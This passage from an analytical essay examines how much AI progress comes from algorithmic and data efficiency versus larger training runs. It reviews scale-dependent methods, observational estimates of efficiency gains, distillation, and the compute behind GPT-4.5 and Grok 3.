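Comparing each new model with an LSTM shows efficiency improving by 56% a year, even though nobody has discovered anything since year 0. If the developer stops enlarging its runs in year 4, this apparent gain stays at 544×. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers shows efficiency gains of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and none when compared with ordinary Transformers.

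A forecaster can easily count such a gain twice, because the Transformer's scaling curve already includes the benefit of its steeper slope. The forecast will be too optimistic if the forecaster treats the historical 56% a year as future progress in methods, multiplies it by future growth in compute, and then reads the result off a Transformer's curve. The compute needed for the next capability step depends on how much a new method saves compared with current ones.

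Steven Byrnes, who writes that he is "not remotely an expert" on the subject, estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core training method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction, have probably improved compute efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year.

### Which other improvements depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2×, which is probably their most doubtful classification. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that estimate much larger gains, of 7× at 10^22 operations and 20× at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps growing with compute. A reader who replied to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's post on LessWrong, suggests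 that earlier comparisons came out low because they trained both designs on the same amount of text, although a mixture-of-experts model needs several times more text per active parameter than an ordinary one. According to this reader, giving each design its own best amount of data yields a gain of 3× for a model that uses 1/8 of its experts at a time and 6× for one that uses 1/32.

If that is right, the curve has become steeper again since 2017 because of a change that most people would call a refinement of the Transformer. A tenfold increase in compute would then improve models more than Gundlach's fits imply.

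In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classed several methods as compute-dependent if their gains depend on scale and compute-independent if not. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they reviewed gave much smaller gains, about 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalization.

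They then trained two sizes of a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time. Two of the methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, simplify attention, which is the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. FlashAttention computes the same attention faster without reducing the number of operations.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
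|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral as the model grew, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But the supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined benefit over the same small change in size, which doesn't fit well with calling them independent. The published numbers also conflict. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline after the same number of steps, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition. Correcting this would strengthen the predicted pattern, but the conflict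 is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. The experiment tested only two model sizes and stopped its runs at about a twelfth of full training, so it can show at most the direction of the effect.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides better evidence on ordinary refinements. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight chips, without changing the data, and the organizers publish every record. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach uses the records to estimate that efficiency at this scale has improved by about 1.6× a year since GPT-2. The gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they are slightly larger for the smaller model. None of the winning techniques has a benefit that clearly depends on scale, as the Transformer's does, and some work only at one particular size.

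### Better data compared with better models

Most of these experiments held the training text constant, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2. The data sets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers scraped far more of the web and trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

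Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of recipes and data sets, with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because models that had learned from different text could not be compared by loss. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A statistical model that added a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

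If the gains multiply, they come to about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. They all came at a fixed budget, so unlike the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, they did not require larger training runs.

It is less clear how much of the twelvefold gain is general improvement. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that the older model Llama 2 probably still beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody wants. Better data moves a model's limited capacity toward things that people value, and benchmarks measure some of those things. It can also move capacity toward the benchmarks themselves. Gundlach raises this possibility for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Models trained on it may do well on the HellaSwag test partly because its text resembles the test's questions.

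Gundlach also thinks that some of the apparent gain comes from how developers used their data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a single pass through a larger collection of similar quality would have been more efficient. He suspects that, with the amount of data held fixed, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four over the period. That would be about the same as the 3.7× gain that Patel and Han found for models.

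### If compute grows more slowly

If most efficiency gains depend on scale, they would slow as compute growth slows, which supports the forecast's claim about physical compute. Researchers limited to small experiments would also miss some good methods. On Gundlach's curves, LSTMs and Transformers perform equally well at around 10^13 operations, so experiments of that size would have given nobody a reason to switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

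Their results roughly imply that freezing compute would slow efficiency gains by almost half, whether the gains are dated to 2012–2023 or 2017–2025. At a fixed 10^18 operations, Gundlach puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 155×, or 1.58× a year. With compute growing as it did historically, the ICML total of 6,930× comes to 2.2× a year. Forethought dates the same gains to 2017–2025 and gets doubling times of 13 months at fixed compute and 7 months with growing compute.

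Even the slower rate may overstate future savings, since most of the 155× comes from the single switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, after that switch, the same experiments predict a saving of only 2.85×, or 1.3× a year. The table below shows how long better methods and data would take, at each of these rates, to match a tenfold increase in training compute.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year at fixed compute | Years to save tenfold |
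|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's experiments, 2019–2023 | 1.3× | 9 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6× | 5 |
| Patel and Han, data and models together | 1.9× | 3.6 |

The forecast is nearly right about physical compute if the rate in the first row holds, because better methods would contribute little to the next step or two. At the rate in the last row, better data and models would provide the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute in less than four years, without a larger run. The rows differ mainly in whether they count gains from better data.

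Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain that, so he considers better data the likelier cause, though better data may also change the slope.

The experiments also bear on the claim that only a new paradigm could reduce the compute needed per capability step. Under the toy formula, the Transformer counts as a new paradigm because it changed the slope. It is the clearest case on record, which fits the view that such changes are rare. But its advantage was small in small runs and became enormous only in larger ones. A successor could therefore exist in 2027 but look like an ordinary refinement, leading people to conclude wrongly that no new paradigm had emerged.

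Forethought adds that history may be a poor guide. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the set available at 10^27 operations could be much richer or much poorer than the one researchers found at 10^20. One reader of the LessWrong post thought that if two changes of slope had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could predict the effect of a third. Another replied that without such changes the remaining improvements were already small, and perhaps running into diminishing returns.

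### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the effect of scale is much smaller if developers measure progress often. He asks whether AI systems that automate research could accelerate progress while the chip supply stays roughly fixed. The answer, like this forecast, depends on how much of the measured efficiency gain would remain if training runs stopped growing.

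He agrees that scale dependence inflates the measurements, and illustrates by how much with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26, so the company reports a gain of 3.3×, but part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was bigger. To remove that part, the company should train a model with 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×, so most of the reported progress remains after the correction.

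The effect is small because compute grows so little between measurements. Comparing a recent model with last year's methods includes only one year of growth, rather than the many years included in a comparison with an LSTM. Based on Gundlach's fitted slopes, if compute triples between two measurements, a change as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers inflates the gain by a factor of 3^0.388, or about 1.5. The inflation disappears in the next comparison, which is between two Transformers.

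Davidson's argument weakens the case that slower compute growth would stop progress in methods, but his numbers are illustrative and he is guessing at how companies measure. He asks them to publish the comparison. The correction also starts from methods that a company found while its runs were growing, so it cannot show how many of them the company would have found if its runs had not been growing.

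His example has another consequence that he does not mention. Tripling compute with the 2026 methods achieves as much as quadrupling it did with the 2025 methods. If that held at every scale, a step that used to take ten times the compute would take about six times. Scale-dependent methods do make progress more dependent on larger runs. But anyone who cites them as evidence that efficiency gains will slow when compute growth slows also has to accept that they reduce the multiple needed per step for as long as compute keeps growing.

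### What small runs cannot show

A training run of 10^25 operations is a million times larger than the largest in Patel and Han's experiment, and the difference could change both of their estimates. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones may have room for almost everything, including low-quality text. Patel and Han note that strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it many times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study that Forethought cites, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The twelvefold gain from data could therefore be much smaller at the frontier. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Developers use it widely, and it might allow data to keep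 improving after human text runs short.

By contrast, small experiments understate the value of better models. Much of the research on model design since 2019 made large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can sit idle waiting for data. Small runs work without the methods that prevent these failures, so experiments at that scale measure little or no gain from them. FlashAttention had a measured gain of 1.06× in Sanderson's small model and none in the larger one, yet it is standard in large-scale training. Work of this kind doesn't reduce the compute that a capability step needs, but without it a developer could not use ten times more compute.

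None of these experiments included reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that the benefits of reinforcement learning grow strongly with scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence. A small experiment could not easily provide any, because a model with 30 million parameters would almost never solve the problems that developers use, leaving nothing to reward.

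## Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Researchers can also estimate efficiency gains from released models, which have the scale, current data and reinforcement learning that small experiments lack. They compare many models' training compute, release dates and test scores to work out how much less compute later models needed for the same score. The estimates range from about 3 to 60 times less compute per year, while the small experiments suggest 1.3 to 1.9 times less. If the higher rates from released models hold for the best models, a capability step needs far less than ten times more physical compute.

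### The threefold estimate

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's pretraining loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard test text. They then took Hoffmann's formula, left out the floor because their data could not pin it down, and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

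L = A/(N · e^(pT))^α + B/(D · e^(qT))^β

Here *T* is the number of years since a reference date, and *p* and *q* are the yearly growth rates in how well models use parameters (N) and data (D). Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate *p* + *q* even if training runs stay the same size. If *p* were 0.4 and *q* were 0.6, matching an old model's loss would take about 2.7 (e^1.0) times less compute each year.

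That total is close to their estimate. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 and 1.8. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to cleanly separate the effects of time and compute.

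The 22,000-fold total that Gundlach's team tried to reconstruct comes from extrapolating these rates over 2014 to 2023. No comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000×. The fit attributes only a 7.2× gain to the Transformer, far below the 352× extrapolated from the LSTM experiments. This is partly because the formula gives both designs the same exponents, so it cannot capture an advantage that grows with scale.

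A more damaging problem is that the formula treats all developers as equally efficient in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes how this can bias the estimate. If a developer with better methods stops at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, models trained on huge data sets will look no better than models trained on small ones. The fit will then understate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Ho's fit gives a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, which suggests this bias may be present. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by that exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, the correction would turn 2.7× a year into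 about 1.1×.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the bias could go in the opposite direction if the developers with the best methods also have the most data. In simulations with a true gain of 45% a year, the fitted estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93%, depending on which of these conditions held. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

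Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, used benchmark scores instead of loss, and related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among the best models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

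Only twelve models determine *k*. Two of the three families imply gains of 4× and 5× a year, and the third implies 20×. The combined range is 1× to 50×.

On the same scale, the best released models gained 0.55 units a year. If the central estimate is right, more than half of that gain would have happened without any growth in training compute. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest runs.

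*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
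|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 16.6× |
| 35 | 5 | 25.9× |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |

The median across all the scores Scher tested is 16× a year, and the weighted average is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The trend for a score of 45 shows how easily a single model can distort these estimates. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less, although training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

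Scher also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls roughly 40× a year. The newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens while reasoning. But the two base models score about the same before any reasoning training, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the saving in training compute. After considering other work, Scher guesses that the overall rate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

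### How much confidence the estimates deserve

In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability currently falls by around 10× a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He says this is a guess that might change from day to day. The estimates he collected range from 1.1× to 300× a year.

His main complaint is the lack of good data. An observational estimate needs each model's training compute, which developers often keep secret, and a test that stays useful for years, which few benchmarks do. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody can work out a reliable trend for it. Fitting a trend to a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a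 year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

Ho still finds a rate of several times a year believable, partly because different approaches agree on it. He points to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. That comparison suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. But the two benchmark-based estimates draw on overlapping sets of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. A rate of 10× a year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, nearly a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are in design.

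The spread in these estimates matters for other forecasts too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or researchers. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

### Falling prices measure something else

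Reports of rapid efficiency gains often refer to the price of using a model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3× a year.

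That 3× happens to match the 2024 estimate, but it concerns inference compute, which a developer can cut by using more compute in training. By Hoffmann's constants, a model half the ideal size for a run of 10^24 operations can reach the same loss if the developer trains it on 2.4 times as much text. Each answer then takes half the compute, while training takes 21% more. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

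### A tenfold step without a tenfold run

The estimates of training efficiency lead to the most direct objection to the forecast. Suppose a developer's best model took 10^26 operations, and the next capability step requires ten times more effective compute. With unchanged methods, the developer needs a run of 10^27. If methods and data become *g* times as efficient every year, each operation counts g^t times as much after *t* years, and the step needs only

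10 / g^t

times more physical compute. At threefold a year, two years of progress make each operation count nine times, and a run of 1.1 × 10^26 is enough. The table applies the formula to the main estimates, along with Byrnes's figure for changes to the core training method since 2018.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year (g) | Physical compute for the step after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
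| Byrnes, core methods only | 1.3× | 7.7× | 5.9× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 3.7× | 1.4× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1.7× | 0.28× |
| Epoch AI's review | 10× | 1× | 0.10× |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 0.5× | 0.025× |

A figure below 1 means that a smaller run than the last one would do. The calculation doesn't assume a new paradigm.

### Matching a capability and reaching it first

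The formula works only if *g* describes the best model of its time, which most of the high estimates do not. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has, from frontier progress, the improvement that better methods bring to the best model at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure, but measuring frontier progress requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with far more compute, and usually nobody has trained a model that way. The forecast needs the frontier rate because it is about the first system to reach each new capability level.

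Distillation is the main reason to expect catch-up to be faster. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which teach it more per token than ordinary text does. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. By the catch-up measure, that is a more than thirtyfold reduction in compute, but it was possible only because someone had already trained the teacher. Epoch AI notes in its review that if the largest run so far is 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy its abilities but doesn't let anyone get greater abilities from 10^25 operations. Synthetic data written by a stronger model has the same limitation.

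The usual compute count hides this because it includes the student's training run but not the teacher's. The best models may also benefit from a teacher. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, o3's own training compute understates the compute needed to produce its abilities.

Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models, because future developers will be able to distill from today's models. That is right for estimating how fast a capability spreads, but distillation doesn't help a developer who is trying to build a model better than any that exists.

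But distillation may not account for most of the measured gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues still got 6× a year after leaving out models they took to be distilled, and Scher reports that their results were similar with those models included. The test is imperfect because developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found a gain of about 9× a year among the models that were most efficient for their date, against 6× among the most capable ones. This fits the idea that catch-up is faster, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

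A rough check suggests that the highest estimates of efficiency growth cannot apply at the frontier. If the training compute of the best models grew fivefold a year and efficiency grew 60-fold, effective compute would grow 300-fold a year. With *k* at 0.168, capability would then rise by 0.96 units a year, but the best models gained 0.55. Efficiency growth of 20× a year implies a gain of 0.77 units, which is also too high unless *k* is as low as the 0.12 found for Llama 3.1. Growth of 6× a year implies 0.57 units, which is close to the observed gain.

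Even a correct frontier rate could mislead if it depended on growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of methods. Better methods help only as long as *A* is below *T*. Suppose both grow fourfold a year. Capability then grows 16-fold, and a researcher who divides out compute will report an efficiency gain of 4× a year. From that rate, 10/g^t predicts that after 20 months the next step will need no extra compute. But if the developer stops enlarging its runs, capability soon sticks at T², and a tenfold rise takes √10, or 3.2, times more compute however long the developer waits. Nobody proposes this as a description of real AI systems. The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers do suggest that real progress has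 had some of this character, which would put the true requirement somewhere above 10/g^t.

### Byrnes's critique and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thinks three well-known figures describe different things, although they seem to confirm one another. The 2024 halving time of eight months mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage at scale, and the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress* mostly reflects distillation into small models. The third figure is a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

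Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. When the company buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and the share drops to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The company might record that recovery as a 1.5× efficiency gain. A forecaster who multiplies this gain by the growth in compute counts the same operations twice. The same mistake in 10/g^t would make the estimate of the compute needed for the next step too low.

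As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open training project by Karpathy. For $73, it matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes roughly splits this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better training methods and 8× from better data. Only the better methods and data reduce the number of operations, by 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year. At that rate, a step that needs ten times more compute today would need 5.9 times more after one year and 3.5 times more after two. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates about 2.2× a year for models of this size, including gains from better data.

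One reader objected that Gundlach's ablations covered only six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that Muon, a newer update rule, cuts the compute needed by about 2× by itself. Byrnes raised the estimate for core methods from between 3× and 5× to 10×, which is the figure behind the 1.3× in the table. The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on the HellaSwag test with about a tenth of their compute and no distillation. Byrnes suspects the reason is better training text, since Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, differences between developers can be as large as years of progress, as Whitfill warned.

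Another reader argued that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given capability only once. Small models improve suddenly when a developer first adopts it, but after that they should improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep the compute requirement falling. A better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so every advance at the frontier lets developers reproduce older capabilities with less compute. If Byrnes is right, catch-up progress depends on frontier progress and would slow down with it, so forecasters could not count on a high catch-up rate to keep the frontier advancing.

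The strongest objection to Byrnes's low figure concerns post-training. Byrnes sets reinforcement learning aside as important but not measurable as efficiency. A reader replied that it can be measured, because a small model with this training matches a much larger one without it. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that the post-training used in early reasoning models improved results on GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and mathematics, by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would.

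## What larger training runs bought in released models

Efficiency estimates show how much less compute developers need to reproduce a capability later. The best evidence on a separate question, how much extra compute improves frontier models, comes from the few cases in which a developer raised pretraining compute about tenfold or more and released the result. Developers have disclosed almost none of the compute figures for these models, so the source of each figure matters.

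### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, but it has given no figure for GPT-4. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates GPT-4's training compute in three ways. Reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10^25 operations, at six per parameter per token. Reports of 25,000 A100 chips running for three months at a third of their top speed give 2.0 × 10^25. The third method multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100, the increase implied by OpenAI's numbering, so it isn't independent evidence of that increase. Epoch AI also used hardware and training time, and estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about 70 times GPT-3's total.

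That 70-fold increase in training compute brought an obvious improvement. GPT-4 beat even GPT-3.5, the model in between, on most benchmarks, and at its launch it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. The smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was harder to notice. Karpathy remembers a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. According to Willison, he recalls that "slam dunk" examples were difficult to find.

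### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, also without disclosing its training compute. Estimates range from 3 to 190 times GPT-4's. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column of the table below divides that 11.4-point gain by the number of tenfold compute increases each estimate implies.

| Origin of the estimate | Multiple of GPT-4's compute | ECI points per tenfold increase |
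|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, apparently from benchmark scores | 3× | 24 |
| Epoch AI's hardware estimate, converted to compute | 5× to 22× | 17 to 9 |
| Karpathy, who tested the model before release | 10× | 11 |
| LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates model sizes | 190× | 5 |

The 3× figure cannot serve as evidence here because, when Epoch AI lacks training details, it estimates a model's compute as the amount that would normally produce its benchmark scores. A large model with poor scores would get a low compute estimate and then look normal for its compute. The 190× figure is probably far too high, since it implies 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

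The hardware estimate is more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Josh You, a data analyst there, says an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. If OpenAI used the chips as efficiently as it had for GPT-4, the run took 5 to 22 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and ten is near the middle of that range. Epoch AI based the cluster size partly on one Microsoft site in Arizona, so its estimate could be too low. In remarks transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian says that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company trained the model across several.

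OpenAI's statements are consistent with a tenfold increase, but some of that increase could have come from better methods. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, placed the model "at that next order of magnitude". In an interview with Big Technology, however, he described OpenAI's predictions as covering an order of magnitude more compute together with "efficiency improvements".

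### What testers found

GPT-4.5 reminded Karpathy of the same hackathon. Everything was a little better, by around 20% according to Fast Company Middle East's summary, but no area was several times better. In his informal poll comparing answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's cheaper general model, people preferred GPT-4o in four rounds out of five. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the type of question.

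The gains were larger on some tests. Willison collected the launch figures:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | A reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | 44% (o1) |
| Aider's coding benchmark | 23.1% | 45% | 60.4% (o3-mini) |
| Price per million tokens written | $10 | $150 | $60 (o1) |

A bigger model can store more facts, which may be why GPT-4.5 did best on factual recall. On coding, where customers were spending money, it did worse than much cheaper models. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, an interviewee named You said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

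Fortune reported that GPT-4.5 never showed a large improvement across the board, and that OpenAI seemed to have chosen a modest name for that reason, but Chen said the name followed the compute trend.

Much of the disappointment arose because buyers compared GPT-4.5, trained with ten times the compute of the original GPT-4, with models that had benefited from two years of other improvements. GPT-4.5 was 11.4 ECI points ahead of the original GPT-4, but hardly anyone still used that model. It was 8 points ahead of the latest GPT-4o and less than 2 ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best earlier model without reasoning training. OpenAI's own reasoning model, o1, already scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5.

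### Whether GPT-4.5 was on trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* defends GPT-4.5 by trying to isolate the effect of pretraining compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods can't have changed much in that time, so the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The essay fits benchmark scores to compute for these models, extends the line to ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds GPT-4.5 on or above the line.

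Ho and colleagues measured the slope of capability against training compute across three Llama families, which allows a similar check. One unit on their scale is worth about 23 ECI points, so their slope predicts a gain of about 9 points from a tenfold increase in compute, or 6 to 10 depending on the family. GPT-4.5 gained 11, so the defense is right that the extra compute produced roughly the expected gain.

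But GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, and by Ho and colleagues' estimate, better methods should have added another 13 points in that time. GPT-4.5 therefore improved about half as much as a run with ten times the compute and fully up-to-date methods should have. The essay's second calculation, which starts from GPT-4 and assumes that methods became four times as efficient each year, has the same implication. It puts the step to GPT-4.5 at 160-fold in effective compute, with more than half of the predicted gain coming from methods.

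One possible explanation is the model's age. Its training data stopped in October 2023, so OpenAI may have decided much of how to train it well before the release. Another possible explanation is weak post-training. A reader of the essay pointed out that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, which makes generations hard to compare without access to the models before post-training.

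### Grok 3 and the larger runs since

The training run for xAI's Grok 3 is better documented. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and 3.0 × 10^25 for its predecessor, Grok-2. It rates both estimates as high-precision because xAI and Elon Musk had said a good deal about the hardware and training time. The two models came out within months of each other, so methods had less time to improve than between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

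A fifteenfold increase in compute raised the ECI score by 8.3 points, or 7 points per tenfold increase. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, found Grok 3 with its thinking mode around the level of OpenAI's strongest models, and was impressed that a team only about a year old had reached it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which upset Scher's trend line, scores almost 3 points higher than Grok 3. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of its training compute is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth of Grok 3's. Anthropic confirmed to the newsletter Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*).

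xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, hardly more than Grok 3, but it scores 7.8 points higher. xAI therefore gained about as much from changing how it used its compute as it had from the previous fifteenfold increase in compute.

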